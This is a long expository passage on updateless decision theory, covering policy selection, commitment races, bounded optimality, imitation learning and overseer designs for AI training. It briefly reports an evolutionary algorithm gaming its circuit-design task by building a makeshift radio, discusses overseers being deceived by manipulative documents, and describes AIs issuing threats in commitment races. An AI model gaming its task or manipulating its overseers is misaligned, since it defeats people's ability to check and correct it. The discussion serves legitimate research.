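
"Pay" is the better entry as long as r is below about 0.99, so a 1% doubt is enough for the designer to write it, though a laptop can remove that doubt in less than a second.

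The designer who calculates the digit before writing the table seems to do best, since she collects the prize if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even. But this works only if Omega looks at the entry she actually wrote. If the digit is odd and Omega asks instead what she would have written had it been even, the answer is "refuse", and she gets nothing. It isn't obvious what that question means, because the digit is the same in every possible world. To answer it, Omega might have to tell a copy of the designer that the digit is even and stop her from checking.

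This puts the second and third premises in tension. The second gives the designer unlimited time so that she can rank all the tables. With that much time she would also calculate the digit, and if it is even, she would write "refuse" in a row where an updateless agent pays. To get the updateless agent's table, we have to imagine a designer who has unlimited time to compare tables but never calculates the digit.

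A practical reason to imagine her that way is that most software designers write programs to do calculations they haven't done themselves. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a problem from Wei Dai in which the designer must settle the agent's decision algorithm before she can compute the millionth digit of pi, although the agent will be able to compute it later. If she thinks even and odd are equally likely, she probably wants the agent to pay despite seeing a proof of the answer.

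### Choosing the table early

To make "before the calculation" precise, we need an account of what someone should believe about mathematics they haven't worked out. A logical inductor provides one by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as it runs. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. A theorem prover settles more statements over time. The prices qualify as a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount. The prices must therefore come to reflect any pattern that a quick program could find, because otherwise some trader could profit from it indefinitely. A share in "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" should cost about 50 cents until the market has had time to compute the digit.

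In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski proposes choosing the table with a logical inductor that has run for only a short time. Let P_t be the inductor's beliefs after t steps, and suppose the agent has to act at step n.

1. The agent takes the beliefs P_f(n) from an earlier step f(n) and uses them to estimate how well it would do with each available policy.
2. It picks the policy with the highest estimate.
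3. It runs the inductor on to step n and gives the later beliefs P_n to the policy, which returns an action.

The table's rows are states of the inductor's later beliefs. One policy might be "take whichever action P_n rates highest", and another "pay Omega whatever P_n implies about the digit". If the digit is still a toss-up at step f(n), the second policy scores higher, and the agent still pays after learning that the digit is even.

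The method also handles a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. Such an agent can work out the forecast before it chooses. If it does, it treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead selects its policy early enough for the predictor to simulate the selection, it doesn't yet know the forecast, and it can see that a policy of taking only the closed box leads to that box being full.

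An agent that chooses its policy in advance doesn't necessarily pay everyone who asks. Suppose an honest predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has termites, or you will pay $100 on reading the letter. There is a 1% chance of termites, which would cost you $10,000. Neither paying nor ignoring the letter affects the termites, though paying might look like good evidence that the house is sound. A policy of paying therefore costs $199 on average and a policy of ignoring the letter costs $100, so an agent that compares policies in advance ignores the letter.

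In one of Demski's examples, a designer builds an agent to plant flowers, gives it arbitrary values, and runs it only after checking that it will predictably plant the flowers. Planting is somewhat bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. An agent that knows it exists has nothing to gain by planting, but one that selects its policy before working out whether it exists will choose to plant. However, if the designer included facts in the agent's starting knowledge that reveal its existence, even selecting a policy at the very start would be too late.

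### Where to stop

The method depends on f(n), which Demski has no principled way to choose. An agent that stops too early may choose a foolish policy because the inductor's beliefs are still chaotic, while one that stops too late already knows the digit and refuses to pay. To be updateless about digits that are easier to compute, the agent has to stop sooner, which means giving weight to stranger possibilities. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than its rivals. A commenter thought people's intuitions about what to be updateless about should guide the choice. Stopping too early could hand control of an AI to beings we don't believe exist, and stopping too late could lose the chance to cooperate with beings that do exist.

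Demski thinks that no choice of f(n) works in at least one problem. His agent occasionally tries a policy at random to learn what happens. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, and otherwise leaves it alone, so the agent should cross deliberately. But if the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove a conditional of this form can also prove its conclusion. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and chooses not to cross. Stopping earlier delays the proof, but the agent still finds it as long as f(n) keeps growing. Demski presents this argument as a sketch and hasn't checked it in detail.

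### Results of thinking that have no row

To select a policy at step f(n), the agent needs estimates of how well each policy would do. Different estimates would lead it to act differently, so in a sense it observes them, but the table has no rows for them. In *UDT1.01*, a ten-part series on LessWrong, Diffractor (2024) calls an observation plannable if the agent could have decided in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if it couldn't or didn't. The garden robot's soil readings are plannable, but its estimate of how much an entry for wet soil affects its prospects is unplanned.

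The obvious remedy is to add rows for the results of thinking. Suppose the garden robot's calculations can give any of ten estimates each morning. Combined with the two possible soil readings, that makes 20 possible observations each morning. The robot's table for two mornings then has 20 + 400 = 420 rows instead of six, and there are 2⁴²⁰ possible tables instead of 64.

Enlarging the table doesn't get rid of unplanned observations. To fill in the 420 rows well, someone has to estimate how an action in the row where the first estimate came out high would affect the robot's prospects in the row where it came out low. The results of these estimates are new observations, and the enlarged table has no rows for them. Adding those rows would require further estimates, which would need rows of their own. For many problems the designer could avoid this by filling in each row separately, but not if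 predictors respond to the table, because then she has to know how they will respond before she can choose it.

Diffractor concludes that an agent can't plan its response to everything, and suggests a weaker requirement so that the agent has no reason to regret being able to think. In every situation it can plan for, the agent should do at least as well using results it didn't plan for as it could have done by fixing an action in advance and ignoring them.

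### How much the designer has to be told

The designer also needs to know how the world responds to each table. A predictor might react to any combination of rows, so a complete description of the environment has to give the probability of each next observation for every history and every table. If O is the set of possible observations, A the set of actions and n the number of steps, Diffractor estimates that this takes about

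|A|^(|O|^n) × |O|^(n+1) numbers.

Discussions of updateless agents usually put all this information into the prior without explaining where it came from. So an agent that never updates may still depend on a huge amount of data that someone had to supply before it started.

Diffractor reduces the amount by assuming that the environment is locally affine. In such an environment, changing one row has the same effect on the probability of an observation whatever the other rows contain. It is then enough to list how much each row affects each observation, which takes about

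|A| × |O|^(2n+1) numbers.

With two actions, two observations and three steps, the general description has 4,096 entries and the locally affine one has 256. With ten steps, the number of entries in the general description is 312 digits long, while the locally affine one has about 4.2 million entries.

The assumption excludes some problems discussed earlier. When Omega pays two copies $20 for choosing different letters, the effect of one copy's entry on the chance of winning depends entirely on the other copy's entry. An agent with a rough idea of its own table can still use a locally affine description to approximate the effects of small changes to that table, as a tangent approximates a curve near one point. Even when such a description is exact, the designer can't always consider the rows separately. The Surprise Game is locally affine, since the chance that the monster is prepared rises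 in proportion to the chance that the agent fights. But the agent's expected utility isn't affine, because it depends on the product of two probabilities.

### Whether early mistakes bind the agent for ever

A designer who writes the table early will get some things wrong, and an updateless agent might act on her mistakes for the rest of its existence. Locally affine environments provide a way to check. If there are two possible actions, the influence of a row on an observation is how much the observation's probability changes, in either direction, when the agent switches actions in that row. An influence of 0.03 is a change of three percentage points. Diffractor calls the list of these influences, one for each row, an influence measure.

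A predictor might control the agent's first observation. If a row's influence on that observation is greater than the probability of reaching the row, the agent's choice there will tend to depend more on how it affects the first observation than on how it affects the agent's present situation. This is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores how much is at stake at each point.

Suppose the designer believes that an inspector decides on the first morning whether the garden robot gets a good plot, based on a forecast of the robot's later behaviour, and that each row of the table influences the decision by 1%. The probability of any particular sequence of soil readings halves every morning. By the seventh morning it is 1/128, or about 0.8%, which is below the row's 1% influence, and from then on the robot gardens mainly to please the inspector. If the inspector doesn't exist, the robot's later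 observations won't correct the mistake, because it still chooses by the designer's original probabilities.

Not every row can have an influence of 1%. The first six mornings alone have 126 rows, so if each did, changing them all in the inspector's favour would raise the probability of a good plot by 126 percentage points, which is impossible. In general, if an environment is locally affine and gives genuine probabilities for every table, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. In each row where the agent defers to the start, the probability of reaching the row is less than the row's influence. These probabilities therefore add up to less than 1, so the agent defers less than once, on average, in its whole life.

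An agent with an unusual history could still be unlucky and defer for ever. Diffractor therefore considers a stricter test. Let m(h_i) be the influence of the row for the first i observations of some history, and μ(h_i) the probability of reaching that row. The test requires that

(1/n) Σ m(h_i)/μ(h_i) → 0 as n grows,

for every history and for the influence on every earlier observation. Each time influence exceeds probability, the sum increases by more than 1. The average is therefore at least as large as the fraction of steps on which the agent defers, and if the average shrinks to nothing, so does that fraction.

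In one bad case, a predictor rewards the agent for following one exact table and punishes it harshly for changing any row. If the designer's prior gives this case significant probability, the influence is high everywhere and stays high however much experience the agent gains.

### Racing to commit

Other agents can give the designer a reason to hurry, even though it seems wise for her to think for as long as she can before committing the agent to anything. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one of them visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve.

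In such a race, a driver loses by learning of the other's commitment before making one, regardless of who commits first in clock time. An agent can learn what another will do just by thinking carefully about it, so each has a motive to commit before thinking very much. Becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, so the designer has the same motive to freeze the prior early.

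Kokotajlo worries that agents will make incompatible commitments without knowing about each other's. He imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies, but define bullying by different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the second AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is 66.7 for the first AI and 33.3 for the second. If each has committed to the theory that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7, and each regards the other as a bully. They might have avoided a war if they had thought a little more before committing. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

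Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that there is no general way for an agent to get the benefits of using information without the risk of being exploited. Learning a fact helps an agent in every situation where the fact matters, but letting its actions depend on the fact can give other agents power over it. An agent might try to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. But if this decision depends on what it has learned, others can still exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless about those facts. Somebody has to choose in advance which information the agent's actions may depend on, and people with different priors will choose differently.

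Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his talk of agents being scared to learn was partly caricature. He is concerned that the earlier self may choose the response badly, which seems right. Yudkowsky's point shows that an updateless agent is consistent, but a designer who knows very little about her opponents can be consistent and still write a terrible row for responding to them.

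Another commenter thought agents could learn as much as they liked if they refused to reward bullies. Suppose that winning at Chicken is worth 1, swerving alone is worth −1, a crash is worth −10 to each driver, and cooperation gives both an average of 0. Against someone who has committed to going straight, swerving is the best response. But if the agent goes straight anyway with probability r, the bully gets (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r on average. This is below 0 once r exceeds 1/11, so a 10% chance of going straight is enough to make bullying worse than cooperating. If somebody bullies the agent regardless, the agent gets 0.9 less on average than it would by always swerving, so this is another row of the table that looks bad once the agent has to act on it. Soto replied that the opponent might have a different idea of fairness and might have committed to punishing the agent's.

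A commenter also suggested treating calculation and observation differently. The agent would act on the results of its own calculations, but would respond to observations as if it had chosen its responses before making them. This is close to taking the designer literally, as someone with unlimited time who knows all of mathematics and nothing about what the agent will see. Such an agent would pay Omega when the request depended on a coin toss, but refuse when it depended on a digit of pi. The commenter accepted the loss in the second case so that the agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and pointed out that other agents might not respect it. An agent that commits before calculating could still take advantage of one that calculates first. Still, this is the only answer to how much the designer should know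 that doesn't require someone to pick a date.

Greater intelligence may not make commitment races much easier to avoid. Soto compares avoiding them to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve because the copy improves too. In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, then claimed only that the method could keep a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

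Soto is more hopeful about teaching an early AI a few things that seem safe for anyone to know. His example is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For instance, two agents might agree to accept the likely result of any fight they would have had, instead of fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.

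### Letting the prior grow

The designer could also let the agent correct her prior later. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents that become aware of possibilities they had never thought of, as Odysseus did when Circe told him about the Sirens. An open-minded agent works out what prior it would have started with if it had known of the new possibility, then follows the best plan under that prior. It remains updateless about everything else. A commenter objected that being able to revoke a commitment reduces its value. The reply was that the agent needn't give up expected value by revoking a commitment when it learns of a kind of opponent it hadn't considered. But an opponent could still exploit this openness by making a threat and then making the agent aware of it.

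Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, would also let the agent update on ordinary facts, after a delay. In his main example, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because of the same coin toss or the same digit of pi. Had the result been different, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid. Each payment is as good as the first under the original prior, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000, and if Omega used a digit of pi, the money has gone to help a version of the agent that could not have existed.

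Demski's alternative, Eventual Learning, uses the beliefs P_f(t) as the prior at time t, where f(t) lags behind t but keeps growing. With a lag of two years, the agent pays Omega 104 times and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because each toss is more recent than its prior. This resembles choosing a policy with a logical inductor, and the designer again has to choose the lag without a rule.

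The delay replaces a permanent prior because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and broad priors include very strange worlds. Demski describes a world of lizards that, like No-mega, reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to refuse Omega. If the designer gives the lizards a probability of one in a million, a reward above about $4.95 billion would make an updateless agent refuse Omega on Earth forever. A designer could instead choose a prior that limits how much one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another, which is similar to limiting total influence.

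Demski raises the objection that an agent that ever updates its prior, even after a long delay, will want to rewrite itself so that it never does. In 2024 he could answer that nobody had proved that updateless agents don't also want to rewrite themselves. A theorem he published with Hsia and Rapoport in 2025 weakens that answer for fair problems. He also answers that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be, just as Alice can trust Bob's judgment on a subject she hasn't studied. An agent that sees its prior as a rough first attempt has less reason to bind itself to it.

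In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a co-author of the original proposal explained that the agent was meant to revise its prior only when it became aware of new possibilities or reflected on how to choose a prior. In that version, the agent would not have to stop paying Omega, because seeing how a coin landed neither makes it aware of a new possibility nor teaches it anything about how to choose a prior.

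Demski also asks what prior a designer should give an AI if she already knows exactly what she values. She would naturally give it her own, but she doesn't know precisely what that is. Suppose she has narrowed it down to two candidates, and a plan has an expected value of −10 under the first and +12 under the second. An AI that permanently gives each candidate equal weight values the plan at +1 and carries it out, even after finding conclusive evidence that the first candidate is hers. The designer would want it to learn which prior is hers and drop the plan. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior they ought to have.

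## How a limited agent approximates the table

Even if the designer has settled what she wants, what she believes and when to write the table, no machine will be able to store it. Under the fourth premise this hardly matters, because an agent that can neither store nor compute the table is still good to the extent that it approximates it. This premise can guide a builder only if small programs can approximate the table closely and closer approximations make better agents.

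### Tables that no machine could hold

Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have at least 10^150 rows, and that the table for a taxi driving for an hour with one video camera would have about 10^250,000,000,000. The observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store, write or learn either table.

A huge table can still have a short program, as the garden robot's does over a long season. The fourth premise depends on whether the tables we would want have programs small enough to run. AI researchers debated this in 1989, when they argued over what Marcel Schoppers had called universal plans. An ordinary planner works out a whole sequence of actions that leads to the goal. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains that a universal plan picks only the next action, then picks again from the resulting situation. It is a table whose rows are current situations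 instead of whole histories.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued by counting that almost all such plans are too large to store. Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a actuators that are each on or off. It can face 2^n situations, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans. Now suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of g gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 kinds of gate, and every gate input and every actuator can take its signal from any gate or sensor. The number of circuits is therefore at most

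16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

For every plan to have its own circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as plans, so the number of gates, g, must grow almost as fast as 2^n, where n is the number of sensors. With one actuator, most plans need about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

Ginsberg doubted that approximate plans would help, such as one that moves the robot 1.5 inches where the exact plan moves it 1.6. Even a circuit that controls only whether the robot acts has one output, and the count is already exponential for one output. His example of a hard task was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", starting from any of more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. He concluded that an agent in an uncertain world has to observe, then think, before it acts.

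The counting argument seems to rule out planning programs too, because a computer running one is also a collection of gates. Ginsberg saw this objection and answered that people do solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and that a machine could copy their methods as long as its surroundings behave predictably.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) used that answer against him, arguing that if predictable surroundings make planning feasible, they can do the same for universal plans. By the same count, vision would be impossible, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an unthinkable number of gates. But vision isn't an arbitrary function, and neither are the other tasks people care about.

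Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks, in a day. Its visual system can place a handful of markers on points in an image, and its central system, a circuit of 152 gates, receives information only about what is at those points. Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table, and then moves it right from block to block until there are no more in that direction. The marker is then at the bottom of the stack to copy. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of it to the table without checking what it is, puts the block in place, and goes up to the next letter. With 45 blocks there are 45! ≈ 10^56 arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them.

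The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which Chapman admits was unrealistic because it read the blocks' positions directly from the program's data. Blockhead's markers also give it a memory, so it can respond differently to the same image, which a universal plan can't do. A designer's table can represent this behavior because its rows are histories.

Schoppers defended universal plans as a trade of space for time. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, wrote that Ginsberg had argued from one extreme of that trade against the other. Five years later, Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, calculated how large the plans become. A world of N blocks has about N^N states, but actual universal plans for it grow only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The saving comes from variables, which let a single entry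 such as "move whatever is on top of the block you need" cover any block. For a domain with w states, Schoppers estimates the size of a plan as proportional to

(w / log w)^k, where k = 1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

Here p is the number of conditions an action requires, v is how many of them introduce a new variable, and b is how many objects each variable could stand for. Without variables, k is 1 and there is no saving. With p = 4, v = 2 and b = 10, k is about 0.45, so the plan grows more slowly than the square root of the number of states.

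By the end of the debate, the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg had never denied that an agent could prepare for every reasonably likely contingency. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that give an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations, and he thought his opponents accepted the distinction.

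I think Chapman was right about tables in general, but the count concerns a table picked at random, which nobody would want. A designer fills in rows for reasons, and the reasons are usually much shorter than the table. But a short program can still be slow. A few lines of code can determine the whole chess table by searching every possible continuation of the game, but they would take far too long to choose a move.

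### How hard it is to find a good table

Finding the best table can also take too long, even for someone who knows exactly how the agent's surroundings work. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied the problem in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the agent always sees the full state of its surroundings, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the agent acts for no more steps than there are states. That makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst cases. Most computer scientists expect no better one exists, though nobody has proved it.

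Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that when the agent may run forever, no algorithm can determine, in every such problem, whether some policy is worth more than a given amount, even with unlimited time. If rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step, the designer can still get as close to the best value as she likes by planning enough steps ahead.

Finding the best tables is harder still for a team of agents. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that even for two agents with separate sensors, the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it provably takes more than polynomial time. A single agent can summarize its history as a set of probabilities for the current state. Two agents can't each do that safely, because each also has to guess what the other has seen and how the other's table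 responds to it. A designer who writes tables for a team of garden robots faces this problem even if the robots all share her values.

These results concern the worst cases, and a real garden may be much easier. But they mean that a builder can't count on a general method that takes a description of the world and returns the best table.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian conclude that the designer should choose a program rather than a lookup table. They argue that because designers control programs, the standard should be one that some program can meet.

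Let V(f) be the expected utility of table f across the environments the designer thinks possible. A *perfectly rational* agent has the table

f* = the table f, out of all tables, with the highest V(f).

Now fix a machine M, and let f_l be the table that M produces when it runs program l. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs

l* = the program l, out of all that M can run, with the highest V(f_l).

Russell and Subramanian call a table *feasible* if some program on M produces it. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, because each action has to arrive on time. In their chess example, a program that searches every game to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. In almost every row of the table this program actually produces, it makes no move while its clock runs down.

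A machine with finite memory always has a best program. A computer with 8 megabytes can hold a finite number of different programs, 2^(2^26), so a designer with unlimited time could rank them all. She could also rule out any program that simulates a gardener, which she couldn't do by looking at tables.

The best program doesn't have to behave like the best table. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, there are three procedures for making the same decision, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds.

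| Procedure | Time needed | Value of its answer | Chance of finishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but a machine that can run only one of them should use the medium one.

Russell and Subramanian's larger example is a machine that reads postcodes and drops letters into bins. It jams if the next letter arrives before it has routed or rejected the current one. They simulated it with 40 neural networks of different speeds and accuracies. The best program got ready to reject the letter, then ran a quick network, then slower ones, and used the best answer it had when the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, this program was worth about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. It still regularly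 rejects legible letters because its networks take time to run, whereas the best table needs no computing time and would never reject one.

Finding the exact best program is usually hopeless, so they also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l meets the standard if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

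V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is a machine k times as fast. In other words, the program is on the right lines if a faster machine is all it needs to match any rival. The standard means little if k is enormous.

The main result is that one program can meet this standard under any kind of time pressure, whether the deadline is fixed, the deadline is random, or an answer loses value steadily with delay. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, and runs them in order. For the three procedures in the table, this gives nothing, quick, quick, slow. Suppose the deadline is t. The first program built for a deadline of t or later has a deadline of less than 2t, and running every program up to and including that one takes less than 4t. A machine four times as fast finishes them all by t, with an answer at least as good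 as any rival's. To stop at the right point, the combined program also needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a threshold for a good enough answer.

### A price for thinking

Russell and Subramanian keep the machine separate from the world it acts on. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring drop that separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Their designer picks a program of limited length. The environment runs the program, with a limit on computation at each step, and may also alter it. The best program is the one with the highest expected utility under the designer's own values and beliefs. As in Dai's 2009 proposal, the designer chooses once and on that basis, but she never has to imagine a table.

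A model can also lower an agent's utility for using more computation, instead of capping how much it can use. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) have the agent choose a Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a program, and make its utility depend on the program's complexity as well as on the outcome. Complexity can mean running time, memory, or how hard the program is to think of. In their example, you win $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, lose $1,000 if you are wrong, and get $1 if you pass. If working out the answer takes long enough to be a nuisance, it makes sense to try a quick method and pass if it fails.

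If you choose the program after hearing the number, the best program is the one that prints the right answer and stops, but you don't know which program that is. Halpern and colleagues therefore let an agent give some probability to mathematically impossible states, such as one where 91 is prime, and to mistaken beliefs about how long a program will run. The same logical uncertainty made it so hard to say when the designer should write the table.

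The effort of thinking can also explain behaviour that looks like bias. Suppose you have to guess whether a claim is true, a right guess is worth 1, each piece of evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and reading each piece takes effort equivalent to 0.05. Guessing after one piece is worth 0.65, reading until two pieces point the same way is worth 0.66, and reading until three do is worth 0.64. It is therefore sensible to stop early, even if the rest of the evidence would have changed your mind. Two people who start with slightly different opinions can then read the same file in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one of them stops before the evidence turns. A designer who could read without effort would use the whole file in every row of the table, but people who depart from that table here aren't necessarily doing anything wrong.

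### What "close" means

We need a way to measure the distance between an agent and the designer's table. Counting wrong rows doesn't work, even in the garden, because the robot loses 1/2 for each wrong row on the first morning but only 1/4 for each one on the second. A robot with three wrong rows, all on the second morning, loses 3/4, while a robot with only two, both on the first morning, loses 1.

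Weighting each row by the chance of reaching it solves this in the garden, where every mistake causes a loss of exactly 1. It fails when some mistakes are worse than others, or when a limited agent has a safe option that the ideal never uses. Suppose the person asking about primes picks large numbers so that "prime" and "not prime" are equally likely, and you have no time to calculate. A designer with unlimited time would have written the correct answer in every row. You would match her table half the time by guessing but earn nothing on average, whereas you would earn $1 a question by always passing, even though you would never match it.

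The natural repair is to measure closeness in expected utility. An agent's shortfall is then

V(best table) − V(agent's table),

and an agent is better the smaller this is. I think this version of the fourth premise is true, but it leaves the table with almost nothing to do. V(best table) is the same number whichever agent we are judging, so ranking agents by shortfall gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. We could leave out the ideal table and never notice. It still provides a ceiling, which shows how much room for improvement remains, though part of that room may be out of reach for any program the machine can run.

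If "close" means giving the same actions, the table sets the standard, but a limited agent does not come close to it. The agent does come close if the word means earning nearly as much utility, but closeness then depends on the utilities rather than on matching the table's entries. Matching actions may still be the best available measure when nobody can write down the utilities and the designer can only supply examples of the entries she wants.

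### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Imitation learning trains a program on such examples. Suppose a designer shows a robot what to do, and the trained robot picks the wrong action with probability e at each step, measured on the histories that come up when she is in control. Suppose also that each mistake adds 1 to its loss. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the robot can lose on the order of eT² over T steps, rather than the eT or so we might expect.

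The extra factor of T comes from where a mistake leaves the robot. It floods a bed, say, and is now facing a kind of history that its designer never produced, so its training included no examples of what to do next. In the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, and has a probability of at most e, so the expected loss is at most

e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2.

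With e = 0.001 and T = 100, a robot that recovers at once from each mistake loses 0.1, and one that never recovers loses about 4.9. If T doubles to 200, the first robot's loss doubles, and the second's rises to about 19.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in which the robot acts, the designer writes down what she would have done in the histories it reached, and the robot trains on those answers as well. If one wrong action can add at most u to the loss when the designer takes over afterwards, the total loss with this training is on the order of ueT. But the designer has to be available throughout training, and has to know what to do in situations her own actions would never have led to, such as a flooded garden.

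In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra attribute part of the penalty for long tasks to counting errors one step at a time. They look at whole runs instead. Suppose δ is the chance that the robot departs from the designer anywhere in a run, and every run is worth between 0 and R. Then the robot loses at most δR on average. This bound can still be as bad as before, since δ may be about eT and R may be about T. But R needn't grow with T if the reward comes only at the end, and δ needn't either if the robot uses the same rule at every step and learns it from complete runs. Foster, Block and Misra find that under such conditions, ordinary imitation with a suitable training objective can avoid the penalty for long tasks.

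All these bounds assume that what happens depends only on the actions the robot takes. With a predictor about, a rare row can matter far more than its frequency suggests. Take the counterfactual mugging, but let the coin land tails only once in a hundred times. "Pay" is now worth

0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899.

A robot trained on thousands of runs might get every row right except the one for tails, where it refuses to pay. It matches its designer in 99% of runs but loses the entire expected gain of $9,899. The bound on whole runs would have put its loss at no more than $101, since no run can be worth more than $10,000 or less than −$100. Anyone who wants an agent to follow an updateless table has to check the rows that almost never come up, which an imitator practises least.

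### A table that people could finish

Another way to approximate the designer's table is to make it small enough for people to write out. William Saunders describes this in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a forum post about one of Christiano's training schemes. In the scheme, a human overseer answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and passing them to copies of an AI system, which then learns to imitate the overseer and copies working together. If each overseer sees only a very short message, there are few enough possible messages that careful people can discuss every one in advance and write down the best response, making the overseer a completed lookup table.

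Restricting an overseer to short messages is safer because, if the messages are short enough, people can examine every possible one beforehand, in a calm moment and with colleagues to consult. Nobody can check every possible long document this way, so an overseer who reads long documents may encounter one that deceives or manipulates them. The designer faced the same risk when she had to read every persuasive falsehood before filling in the rows of her table.

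People could write out the whole table only if the messages were very short. Twenty bits allow 1,048,576 messages, slightly more than the number of ways to pick two words in order from a list of a thousand. If each row took an hour, a hundred people working 2,000 hours a year would finish the table in a little over five years. If messages were forty bits long, they would need about 5.5 million years.

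The main doubt is whether such an overseer could do much. People who translate a sentence or recognise a face draw on a great deal of knowledge at once, and can't always say how. To do either with short messages, somebody has to turn that skill into explicit steps, and the steps may not reproduce it. Checking each row separately also doesn't settle how the rows work together. The right response to a message depends on what other copies will do with it, so the writers have the same problem as the copies who each filled in one row for the garden. And if one use in 10,000 calls up a bad entry, a task with 100,000 steps will contain about ten bad answers. Unlike the designer's table, the finished table is a real object that anyone can inspect. But it specifies only a component, and the behaviour of the whole system would still be far too large to write out.

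### Whether knowing the ideal helps

The ideal may still help people build good agents, even though it is a poor standard for judging them. Soares and Fallenstein defend this view in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They argue that people should understand a solution before designing a shortcut to it, and that someone who can't define the best decision in theory probably isn't ready to build a machine that looks for it in practice.

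They don't think testing can replace this understanding. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. It would have evolved one in simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers. A very capable system will also meet situations that its designers neither tested nor imagined, so the designers need a reason to expect it to make good decisions there.

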